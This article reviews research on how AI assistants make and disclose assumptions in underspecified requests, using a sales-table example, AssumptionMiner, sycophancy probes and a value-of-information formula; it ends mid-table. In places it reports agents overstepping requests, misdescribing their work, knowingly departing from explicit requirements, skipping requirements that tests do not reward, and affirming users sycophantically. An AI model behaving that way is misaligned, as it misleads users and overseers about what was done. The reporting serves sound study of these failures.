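# Which of an AI's assumptions to surface, and in what form

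## Why an assistant has to assume things, and how it can say so

An AI assistant is a program, today almost always built on a large language model, that carries out requests in ordinary language. These requests are usually *underspecified*, meaning they leave open something the assistant must decide in order to act. An *assumption* is a choice that the request did not settle, that the output depends on, and that could reasonably have gone another way. Most assumptions are harmless and don't need to be mentioned, but a few change the answer in ways the user often cannot detect from the answer alone. Designers of assistants therefore have to decide which assumptions to show and in what form.

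The problem has grown as assistants have begun to take actions as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*. A *coding agent* reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands there. One short request can set off dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and many of them involve choices that the user never made.

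### Why requests are incomplete

People leave things out when they talk. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats this underspecification as a common feature of human language. It works well between colleagues because they share a background, which an assistant often lacks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday office examples. "List top customers" leaves open whether "top" means by revenue or by count, and "Use the latest dataset" leaves open which dataset and where it is.

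Users also omit what they do not yet know. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked one such agent questions from their own work and reworded each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final wordings, the final question contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit on scope (a period, a place, a population), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample of three people is very small, and the team looked only at questions that had failed the first time, so these percentages describe what is missing from failed requests.

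Telling users to write longer instructions helps less than one might hope. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models inferred requirements missing from a prompt 41.1% of the time by default, but that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed. Spelling out every requirement did not consistently help, because the models followed instructions imperfectly and requirements can conflict. Models have improved a good deal since, but they still have to guess any requirement that nobody has written down.

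### An example: last quarter's sales

Suppose a user gives an assistant a spreadsheet of orders and asks for "last quarter's sales by region". The assistant returns a small table of regions and totals. On the way it has made five assumptions:

- It takes "last quarter" to mean the last calendar quarter. If the user asks in November, that is July to September. In a company whose fiscal year starts in February, the last quarter ran from August to October.
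- It subtracts refunds, so the totals are net sales. The user may have wanted gross sales.
- It deletes 14 rows that look like duplicates. Some of them could be real orders, from a customer who bought the same thing twice.
- It rounds to whole dollars.
- It lists the regions alphabetically, where another analyst might have put the largest first.

The user can see the rounding and the order of the regions at a glance. A table headed "Last quarter's sales by region" doesn't show the other three choices, and some of those deserve a mention more than others. The wording of the request also makes a missing detail easy to overlook, because "last quarter" sounds complete. Pu and colleagues removed information from well-specified tasks in several ways. When they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident and wrong assumptions. When they deleted the detail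 altogether, agents were more likely to notice that something was missing.

### Three responses to a gap

If the assistant is unsure which kind of quarter the user means, it can ask, "Calendar or fiscal quarter?" and wait for the reply. It can also choose the calendar quarter and say so by writing "July to September" above the table. Or it can make that choice without saying so and provide the same table without the dates.

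Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking the user questions: a question interrupts the user, it delays the work until an answer arrives, and too many questions reduce the user's trust.

In many ordinary cases, OpenAI's guidance favours making an assumption and stating it over asking a question. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and adds that a trivial question may be better as a stated assumption that the user can correct. For example, when a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. A reply that only asks which Rochester counts as a violation. But when a user asks for the roster of "the giants", a name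 that several professional teams share, the assistant should ask which team they mean, unless it already knows which one they follow. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for software developers, includes a prompt that tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. Another prompt in the guide reserves questions for a significant change in scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision that the user must resolve, or an irreversible or destructive action.

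What agents did in an experiment was often something else. Wen and colleagues took questions from three existing benchmarks, removed the scope, the technical terms, the preferences or all of these, and gave the results to three research agents. They sorted the responses into Ask, Assume (the agent recognised the gap and went ahead on an explicit assumption) and Unaware (the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap). The shares varied with the agent, the benchmark and the kind of information removed:

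| Response | Lowest share of runs | Highest share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0% | 18% |
| Assume | 3% | 53% |
| Unaware | 47% | 97% |

A user can't tell an Unaware run from a silent choice. The share of users who would have seen an assumption may be lower than the middle row suggests, because the classification used the agents' reasoning as well as their final answers. Current systems may do better, since two of the three agents ran on compact models and the third on GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

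The experiment also shows that a silent choice is hard to catch because an answer's citations can hold up even when it addresses a different question. With all three kinds of information removed, the answers' scores for meeting the original need fell by 26% to 65%, but the share of citations that supported the claims beside them did not change significantly. One question was about nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug against bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42.

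Stating an assumption does not make it correct. In three of the four conditions, the runs with stated assumptions lost more quality than the Unaware ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may recognise a gap mainly when the user's intent is least clear, so the runs with stated assumptions may have been harder from the start. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure. It also covered only the first answer, while the benefit of stating an assumption comes afterwards, when the user reads it and objects.

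### How often the choices go wrong

The largest body of evidence from real use is about coding agents, whose users often keep full transcripts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Most came from chat histories that developers had published alongside their code. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions that developers had agreed to make public.

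The researchers looked for episodes of *misalignment*, which they defined as breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A language model read the sessions and proposed 29,896 episodes. A second pass removed those the transcript did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a random 200 of these, and the team put the share of genuine episodes at 93%.

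The agent misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes. The analysis traced 44.10% of those misreadings, or roughly 1,900 episodes, to an underspecified request. The second percentage is less reliable than the first, because the model's labels matched the experts' 84% of the time on the kind of failure but 72% of the time on the cause. The two human experts agreed with each other on the cause in only 65% of cases.

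These figures are shares of complaints, so they do not measure how likely any one assumption is to be wrong. Episodes of all kinds occurred at a rate of 0.132 per turn in code editors and 0.051 per turn in command-line sessions. Underspecified instructions were a cause of about 18% of the episodes in editors and 11% of those at the command line. Developers therefore objected to the results of such instructions roughly twice per hundred turns in editors and less than once per hundred at the command line.

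A developer working on a page of trending memes asked an AI agent, "could we paginate?" The agent said yes and built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down the page. The developer had apparently expected separate pages with a control for moving between them, and asked how to get to the next page. The agent answered that this was unnecessary because the page already had "infinite scroll pagination". In its first reply, the agent had listed making the page scrollable as an item in a plan, but it had not told the developer that the request had two common readings and that it had picked one.

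In another session, a developer asked why one slide of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and switched the document to the squarer 4:3 format. This was a bigger overstep than the infinite scroll, since the developer had asked only for an explanation. But the agent plainly reported the change, and the developer replied in the next message that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape.

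Most of the episodes (90.50%) took extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust, but did not damage the system. Only 9.33% of the episodes (1,504) had a resolution visible in the transcript. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The agent corrected itself in 2.99%, and the developer took over in the remaining 5.52%. The 91.49% figure is raised by the study's design, because the researchers counted an episode only if the developer had objected. It is still fair to conclude that agents rarely found the mistake unaided in the episodes with a visible resolution.

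That counting rule also creates the study's main limitation, because Tang and colleagues could see only the errors that users objected to in the chat. The figures leave out developers who quietly repaired the code by hand and those who never noticed anything wrong. This second group matters a great deal for assumptions. A user who copies July-to-September sales into a report on August to October has no reason to complain until someone else finds the error. Session logs therefore undercount the assumptions that most need disclosure, and nobody can tell from the logs by how much.

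### Four forms of disclosure

An assistant that chooses and says so still has to decide where to put the information. In the sales example it could use any of four forms, or several together:

- **Diffs and change logs.** A *diff* displays exactly what changed between two versions of a file, here the 14 rows that have gone from the spreadsheet, while a *change log* is a written description that stays with the work, such as a note in the file that reads "Removed 14 apparent duplicates".
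- **End summary.** In its closing message the assistant tells the user what it did, for instance that it used July to September and subtracted refunds, though such a message can leave things out.
- **Inline flag.** A mark or note sits at the spot where the assumption applies, such as "net of refunds" beside the heading of the totals column.
- **Confidence marker.** A word, number or visual cue tells the user how sure the system is, as when the assistant calls the 14 rows "probably duplicates".

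Programmers most often see the change log in a *pull request*, a proposal to merge changes into a shared project. The author describes the changes, and other developers can read the description next to the diff before they accept the work.

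## What counts as an assumption, and how a system can find its own

An assistant can use these forms only for assumptions that it or another program has already found. Finding them requires a definition precise enough to apply to a particular piece of work. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) provides such a definition for computer code, along with a tool that lists a program's assumptions and lets a developer change them.

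### Three conditions

Wu's *implicit assumption* is the general notion of an assumption applied to code. An assumption is implicit in this sense when the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative also fits the prompt but would lead to meaningfully different code.

Two versions of the code are "meaningfully different" if someone could observe them behaving differently on at least one input the prompt allows, so a different variable name does not count.

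Wu's main example is the prompt "Implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token." A typical program written from it makes at least five assumptions. It stores each password as a *hash*, a scrambled version kept in place of the password, and makes the hash with MD5, an old and broken method. It also issues session tokens that never expire, raises a bare error after three failed attempts, keeps its sessions in memory and searches its records one at a time. The prompt also allows bcrypt, a stronger hashing method, which would store a different value from MD5 for every password. A person logging in would notice no difference, and a test that only checks whether the right password works would pass with either method. Wu calls such code "working-but-wrong".

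The other example is a seven-line program that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. It contains four assumptions. It returns the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers themselves, it expects exactly one valid pair, and it returns an empty list if there is none. It also uses a hash map, a lookup table that takes extra memory to save time, where a simpler program would try every pair.

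The hash map fits the definition least clearly. If only one pair works, both methods give the same answer, so the choice counts as an assumption only if speed and memory use are observable behaviour. If several pairs work, the answers can differ. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and a target of 5, a typical hash-map program finds 2 and 3 first, while a program that tries the pairs in order finds 1 and 4. Such borderline cases are common, since choices about performance make up 22% of the assumptions in Wu's benchmark.

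### Hard cases

Read literally, the conditions count far too many choices as assumptions. Using ordinary digits in the table of last quarter's sales would be one, because Roman numerals would also fit the request. The alternative has to be one that a reasonable user might have wanted, which depends on the user as well as the request. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, has the same difficulty in separating behaviour that a task description states, behaviour that it implies, and behaviour that the reference solution merely happens to have. What a description implies depends on the reader's background knowledge. If everyone at a company works by the fiscal year, an employee has no assumption to disclose about what "last quarter" means, but an assistant that has never seen the company's calendar is still making one.

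A departure from an explicit instruction is not an assumption under this definition, because the prompt settled the matter. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe how an agent considers an option that meets a requirement, then chooses one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one task, a function had to repair the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted correctly. The agent chose a design that could overwrite them, and wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its code failed two of 69 tests.

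Wang and Zhang sort the reasons for departing from a requirement into four types: the agent reinterprets the requirement, decides that some cases will not arise, settles for a weaker version, or sees a conflict with another requirement. The reason is often an assumption in Wu's sense, but the user also needs to hear about the departure. An agent that says only "I took 'preserving' to mean that the fields stay in the record" makes a broken instruction sound like an open question.

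A factual guess differs from an assumption because it can be checked without knowing what the user wants. If the assistant converts euros to dollars at a rate it is unsure of, a currency table can settle the matter. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions around this difference. One question in each set has a single right answer, so any doubt comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Another can be answered correctly in several ways, for example by naming either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third omits a detail needed to answer it.

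The team tested 16 ways of scoring a model's confidence, and all of them got worse at picking out bad answers when the test included incomplete questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the result for the model's own stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.422. A designer therefore can't determine from a low confidence score alone whether the system should look something up or tell the user about a choice.

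Errors and reasoning steps are easier to separate from assumptions. An error is wrong even on the assistant's own reading of the request, so no preference of the user's would make it right. A reasoning step follows from the request and from choices already made, which leaves no alternative to disclose. The sales example can supply a case of each:

| Item | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
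| Assumption | "Last quarter" means the calendar quarter | What the user meant |
| Factual uncertainty | Whether 14 similar rows record the same orders twice | The original order records |
| Error | The total for one region leaves out August | A check of the arithmetic |
| Reasoning step | In November, the last calendar quarter began on 1 July | It follows from the choice of calendar |
| Departure | The user asked for every region and the table omits a small one | The request itself |

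One action can combine several of these. When the assistant deletes the 14 rows because it guesses they are duplicates, it makes an assumption about a fact and also chooses to delete the rows rather than keep and mark them. If it discloses only the deletion, the user won't learn that it was unsure whether the rows were duplicates.

### Beliefs about what the user wants to hear

Assumptions about a user's motives also meet Wu's conditions. *Verbalizing LLMs' Assumptions to Reduce Sycophancy*, a workshop abstract, gives the example of someone who asks "does my outfit look OK?" The person could want reassurance or a frank opinion, and the two call for different replies. The assumption shows in the reply's tone and in what it leaves out rather than in any particular sentence, so a tool that ties each assumption to a line of output would have trouble placing it.

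Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, tried to find models' assumptions about users by asking the models for them. Sycophancy here means affirming users too much. With an open-ended prompt, they asked for the three most likely "mental models" of the user. With a structured prompt, they asked for a score from 0 to 1 on each of nine dimensions, including whether the user is seeking validation and whether the user is right.

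The researchers gave models the open-ended prompt with 500 messages from each of several collections. For personal advice questions and accounts of conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of the responses. For ordinary chat logs, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing. One collection contained only posts by people who were in the wrong, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. "Seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses to these posts and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

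A model's account of its assumptions may not match what produces its replies. Cheng and colleagues have two kinds of evidence that the two are connected. Models that gave a high score to "the user is seeking emotional support" then wrote more validating replies, with a correlation of 0.62. The team also trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict an assumption's score from a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Replies became more validating when the researchers shifted that activity in the direction a probe had found, and less validating when they shifted it the other way. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity made replies vaguer. The researchers don't claim that models hold beliefs, and they acknowledge that the probes may have picked up related features of the language.

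*Social Priors* (2026) reused the same prompts on another model with 300 advice questions and found a weaker correlation, 0.31, between stated assumptions and validating replies.

Cheng and colleagues also asked people what they expect. For questions phrased to seek reassurance, 94% of answers named emotional support or encouragement as the aim when the question went to another person, compared with 58% when it went to an AI. For posts from the Reddit forum, the figures were 68% and 54%. The wording may explain some of the gap, because participants judged someone else's aim in the human version but imagined asking the question themselves in the AI version. More than half still expected support from the AI, so the models' assumption that people want support is right for most of these questions but wrong for a large minority. That assumption is therefore a good candidate for disclosure, if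 the assistant can state it without sounding presumptuous.

When models scored their assumptions before replying, their replies could become more sycophantic than usual. A designer could avoid this by asking for the assumptions in a separate copy of the conversation.

### How AssumptionMiner works

For code, Wu's tool goes from finished program to corrected program in five steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model receives the prompt and the code. In the first phase it lists every design decision that the prompt does not require and names a realistic alternative to each. In the second phase it puts the list into a fixed format. One prompt covers both phases.
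2. **Records.** Each entry holds a description, a category, a reason for the choice, one or more alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a severity of low, medium or high. The severity is the model's own rating of how much the assumption matters, and a person can override it.
3. **Links to the code.** The tool searches for words from the description and the alternatives in the parts of the program where that category usually occurs. It then narrows the match to the smallest block that contains them.
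4. **Review.** The developer sees the records as red, amber and green cards beside the code, coloured by severity. Hovering over a card highlights the lines it concerns. The developer can rewrite the description or pick an alternative, and nothing changes until they press a button to regenerate.
5. **Regeneration.** The model rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines on either side for context, and leaves the rest alone.

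In the login example, the developer confirms four assumptions and changes MD5 to bcrypt. The tool then rewrites the hashing function and leaves the session code unchanged.

Wu describes the list as generated in the same step as the code, but the published procedure takes finished code as its input. The model therefore infers the "reason for the choice" from reading the code, even if the same model wrote it. This usually does little harm, since the developer mainly needs to know what the code does and what else it could have done.

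### How well it finds them

The benchmark contains 180 Python tasks with 676 assumptions, or 3.8 per task. To score a tool, Wu compares its list with a reference list for the same code. *Precision* is the share of the tool's items that match the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference items that the tool found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If there are four assumptions to find and a tool lists one of them and nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.4.

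The best result without GPT-4o came from merging the lists of two openly available models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Precision was 0.810 and recall 0.823, for an F1 of 0.816, compared with 0.225 for a program that only read the comments in the code.

The 0.816 depends on a generous rule that counts a match whenever two items belong to the same category. In the two-number program, "expects exactly one valid pair" and "returns an empty list if there is none" are both error policy, so a tool that named one would get credit for the other. When the descriptions also had to refer to the same decision, F1 fell to 0.66. At that score, roughly a third of the items on the list would match no decision in the reference, and the list would miss about a third of the reference decisions. The stricter score is approximate because a program judged whether two descriptions were similar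 enough, and it agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs.

Results also varied by category, here under the generous rule:

| Category | Assumptions in benchmark | F1, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | F1, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 203 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Error policy | 166 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Performance | 151 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Data format | 143 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Persistence (how data is stored) | 8 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
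| Security | 5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Scores are lowest for security, where a missed assumption could do the most damage. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed seven security assumptions, three of which were among the five in the reference. Some false alarms described protections that did not exist, such as tokens that expire after an hour. With only five cases, one more or fewer match would change the score considerably, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how reliably a model finds security choices.

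All of these figures depend on the reference list, which GPT-4o drafted with the same prompt that the tool uses, so some of the agreement may come from the prompt. For this reason, Wu treats GPT-4o's own F1 of 0.884 as secondary evidence. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 assumptions proposed for 30 new tasks and removed two. Nobody checked the 567 assumptions for the other 150 tasks, which came from two well-known sets of short exercises. The developers also judged only what GPT-4o had proposed, so a model that found an assumption GPT-4o had missed would lose precision.

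The programs averaged about 11 lines, while an assumption in a real project can spread over many files. The models all date from 2024, so current ones would probably extract more from the same code. The net effect of these two limits is unknown.

### What happens after a correction

A developer can correct an assumption in place only if the tool finds the right lines. Wu tested this on the 109 assumptions that the developers had approved, counting a link as correct if the lines it marked and the true lines overlapped by at least half of their combined extent. The tool linked 56.9% correctly and a plain keyword search linked 60.6%, though the tool's regions matched the true lines slightly more closely on average. Having Qwen2.5-Coder-32B choose the lines raised the figure to 64.2%. Even then, more than a third of the cards would highlight the wrong lines or too many.

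To test regeneration, Wu took the most severe assumption in each of the 180 tasks, replaced it with its first listed alternative and had GPT-4o rewrite the linked lines. Wu measured the size of the change as the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer version:

| Method | Size of change | Code that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| AssumptionMiner | 0.244 | 83.3% |
| Model edits the whole program in place | 0.306 | 100% |
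| Model rewrites the function | 0.549 | 100% |

The failures mostly came from one assumption depending on another. For example, after a switch from MD5 to bcrypt, code that handled a wrong password might still expect the old hashing routine. Code that compiles can also still be wrong, and Wu did not test whether the new code did what the revised assumption required. On this evidence, editing the whole program in place looks like the safer way to apply a correction, though the change is slightly larger. The list of assumptions would be just as useful for that, because it shows the developer what to correct.

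### Comparing several outputs

A system can also look for assumptions without asking a model to list them. If a prompt leaves a choice open, the model may choose differently across several attempts. For a coding task, the system generates several programs, runs them on the same inputs and groups those that give identical results. More than one group suggests that the prompt left something open.

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly define a requirement as ambiguous for code generation only if two plausible readings give different outputs for some input. One of their examples asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The other drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 5].

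The method fails when a model makes the same assumption every time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, sampled three models ten times on short Python tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. One task asked for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. The models' programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number.

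Taking more samples makes a system more likely to find a second reading, but it also costs more. If a second reading turns up in 1% of a model's attempts, the chance of missing it in k attempts is 0.99^k, which drops below 5% at about 300 attempts. Richter and Papadakis estimated that 300 attempts at each of 378 tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $1.30 for one attempt at each. More samples can't reveal a reading that the model never produces, so a model may have only one answer to a question that is in fact ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes a related distinction between the number of correct answers a question has and the number that a given model can reach.

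Using more than one model is a partial remedy. Mitsui's *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites a test on ambiguous requirements in which two programs from the same model differed on 28% of inputs and two from different models differed on 57%. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found variation in data analysis, where AI analysts using different models and assigned different personas drew different but defensible conclusions from the same data. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) takes a collection of such analyses and uses their code and accompanying text to identify where they diverge and the options at each point. People then judge which options are acceptable. For the sales spreadsheet, this approach could show that some analyses subtract refunds and others do not.

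Disagreement between outputs still needs interpreting. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about how many levels Pac-Man has. Both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing, are valid answers. A system that treated varied answers as a sign of error put the chance of a mistake at 73.8%. Outputs can also vary because agents skip work. *TestJack* notes that agents may recognise an implied requirement but ignore it, because tests often give no credit for meeting it.

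This comparison can use formal logic instead of programs. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had a model translate each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times, then used a solver to check whether the translations were equivalent. This check flagged 12 requirements. Two requirements in the set gave thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so a flow of exactly 200 falls in both ranges.

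### Having a model review the work

A second model, or a second call to the same one, can review the work, but what it finds depends heavily on the question it is asked. Mitsui took ten short programming tasks, each with one known open decision, and showed a model the description, the tests and the finished program. When asked where the program might diverge from what the user intended, the model named the decision in 4 of 30 reviews. When Mitsui directed the review at the description instead, the model named the decision in all 30, but it also listed a median of seven points per review. Automatically written tests were a poor substitute for either kind of review, since 42.7% of 600 test suites from three models contained no test that could tell the two readings of the task apart.

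Wang and Zhang found a similar effect with departures from instructions. Just before an agent wrote code, they sent it a message that appeared to come from the project's maintainers. In it, they asked for advice on revising the task description, specifically where the agent had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. In the next message, they admitted that the maintainers had not sent the first, and the agent then rechecked each choice it had reported. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent reported departures or possible departures in 61 of 113 tasks and completed 49.6% of all the tasks. When the researchers asked the same question without the advisory role, it completed 43.4%, the same as with no intervention. When they asked it to check its plan for mistakes, it completed 44.2%. These figures come from single runs and measure completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence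 about what the agent would admit. They are consistent with Mitsui's result, and together the two studies suggest asking a model what it decided without asking whether the decision was a mistake.

The wording of the question also affects how well a model identifies its assumptions. On Wu's 30 new tasks, asking for a list of assumptions gave an F1 of 0.41, against 0.59 for the two-phase prompt. Asking the model what it would have wanted to clarify before coding gave 0.37, because the model raised hypothetical questions and missed choices made in the code.

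Mitsui combines review with execution. A model first names the points that a description leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that differ only there, and the system keeps the point if some input makes their results differ. For a function that computes the volume of a sphere, a radius of 3.5 gives the same answer under every reading, but a radius of −2 gives an error in one program and −33.51 in the other. The user can then choose between the two results. On 40 short tasks, each of two recent models produced an input that separated the known readings in 37. After stricter checks, 34 and 36 of the tasks had a usable record of the intended decision. Because the programs are written to differ on the point, the method can expose an assumption that a model would otherwise make every time. It still depends on the model naming the point, and it doesn't measure how much each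 point matters to the user.

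## Which assumptions are worth the reader's attention

The sales table involved only five assumptions, but a long task can involve hundreds, and no user will read them all. To compare them, a designer can estimate how much loss a user avoids by reading about each one, then subtract the value of the time spent reading.

### A measure of what a statement is worth

Five quantities go into the estimate:

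- *p*, the chance that the assumption is wrong
- *d*, the chance that the user catches the error if the assistant states the assumption
- *u*, the chance that the user catches the error anyway
- *L*, the loss if the error stands
- *c*, the *reading cost*, meaning the time and attention the user spends on the statement

If the assistant says nothing, the expected loss is p × (1 − u) × L, because the assumption has to be wrong and the user has to miss it. If the assistant states the assumption, the expected loss becomes p × (1 − d) × L. The user also pays the reading cost, whether or not anything is wrong. The value of stating the assumption, V, is the difference between the two:

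V = p × (1 − u) × L − [p × (1 − d) × L + c] = p × (d − u) × L − c

This simplifies *value-of-information* reasoning, a decision-theory method that weighs how much a piece of information would improve a decision against what it takes to get it. Pu and colleagues apply the method to questions, proposing that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, though they leave the full calculation to later work. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) had already used expected benefits and drawbacks to decide when software should act on a guess about the user's goal, ask about it, or leave the user alone.

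An assumption is *consequential* when L is large and u is small, so that a mistake would harm the user a lot and the user would probably miss it. It is *trivial* when L is small or u is close to 1. Neither label depends on p, so an assistant can be almost certain of a consequential assumption, in which case stating it may be worth little.

### The sales example in minutes

The numbers below are invented, and losses are in minutes of the user's time. Assuming the wrong quarter loses 240 minutes, which could be an afternoon spent correcting a report and writing to everyone who received it. Each statement takes 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, to read.

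| Assumption | p | d | u | L | Gross value, p × (d − u) × L | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Last quarter" means the calendar quarter | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 240 | 28.8 | 28.7 |
| Sales are net of refunds | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 90 | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| The 14 deleted rows were duplicates | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 120 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Whole dollars are precise enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Regions go in alphabetical order | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

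An assistant that ranked these assumptions by doubt alone would order them badly. Refunds and the order of the regions would tie for first, and the quarter would come third. A user who read only the top two items would learn that the regions were in alphabetical order, which is obvious from the table, but not which months the table covers.

Ranking by loss alone also fails, since it puts the deleted rows above the refunds. Multiplying p by L ignores what the user can already see, though it happens to give the right order here. Suppose the assistant had also reported the totals in euros, with a euro sign beside each one. With the same p and L as for the quarter, but a d of 0.95 and a u of 0.9, mentioning the currency would have a gross value of 2.4 minutes, compared with 28.8 for mentioning the quarter.

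The assistant can sometimes reduce the loss instead of describing the risk. If it moves the 14 rows to a separate sheet, the user might need only 10 minutes to put them back, so the gross value of mentioning them falls from 6 minutes to 0.5.

The formula leaves out some burdens, such as the time a user may spend checking an assumption that was right. If one user in ten spends five minutes confirming that the assistant was right to subtract refunds, this adds 0.7 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.35 minutes. That is more than three times the reading time, but still small compared with 16.2 minutes.

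Assuming a fixed reading time for each item also justifies mentioning assumptions that are very unlikely to be wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, the quarter would be worth mentioning even if the chance of error were only 1 in 1,400. Dozens of assumptions in a long task could qualify on that basis, but each added item takes attention away from the others, so the total reading time understates the harm of a long list.

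### Load-bearing and linchpin assumptions

Planners and intelligence analysts had to choose which assumptions to examine long before language models existed. James Dewar and colleagues at the research institute RAND developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army, and Dewar described it in a 2002 book of the same name. Planners list a plan's assumptions and look for those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. It is *vulnerable* if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

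A load-bearing assumption has a large L, and a vulnerable one has a p too high to ignore. The method has no counterpart to d or u, because the planners who use it already have the list of assumptions in front of them.

In RAND's sense, an assumption is vulnerable if later events could make it false, but the user knew what "last quarter" meant before the assistant began. The term fits better if the assistant produces the sales table automatically every three months. The company might change its fiscal year, so an assumption that was right in the first report could be wrong in the fifth. Dewar's method uses *signposts*, which are events that planners watch for as a warning that an assumption is failing. An assistant could similarly check whether the period labels in the file have changed since the previous report.

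Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the US intelligence agencies' standards for written analysis, requires analysts to state an assumption explicitly when it is the *linchpin* of an argument or fills a key gap in the information. They should also explain how their judgement would be affected if the assumption is wrong.

A linchpin has a large L because the conclusion fails if the assumption is false. An assumption that fills a gap tends to have a higher p, because no evidence supports it directly, and a lower u, because the reader has nothing to check it against. Whether an assumption is a linchpin depends on the conclusion. If the user only wants to know which region sold the most, and the West leads by a wide margin in both quarters, the choice of quarter is not a linchpin, even though it changes every number in the table.

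Meeting the duty to explain the consequences raises d. A hurried reader may not notice the problem when told "Figures cover July to September", but the conflict is plain in "If your fiscal year starts in February, last quarter was August to October". If the longer wording raised d from 0.8 to 0.9, the gross value would rise from 28.8 to 33.6 minutes, and the reader would spend only a few more seconds reading.

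Both tests spare the analyst from inventing numbers, but they don't rank the assumptions that pass. The linchpin rule also sets no minimum for p, so an analyst has to state a linchpin even when it seems almost certain. According to the formula, that would sometimes waste the reader's time. But it also protects readers from overconfident analysts, who would underestimate p.

### Testing whether a missing detail changes the outcome

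These tests rely on someone's judgement of what would happen if an assumption failed. Pu and colleagues built LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) to find out by experiment. They take a task that contains all the necessary information, remove a detail, and run agents on the incomplete task.

A language model first splits the task description into removable pieces of information. It scores each piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 for *criticality*, meaning whether the task would fail without it, and for *guessability*, meaning whether an agent could infer it from the rest. The two scores give a priority:

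priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An essential detail (1) that an agent has a fair chance of inferring (0.5) therefore gets a priority of 0.5. This priority is a rough version of p × L, with the lack of guessability standing in for p and criticality for L. It doesn't account for whether a user would notice the mistake.

| Test | Chance of error (p) | Loss (L) | What the user would catch (d and u) |
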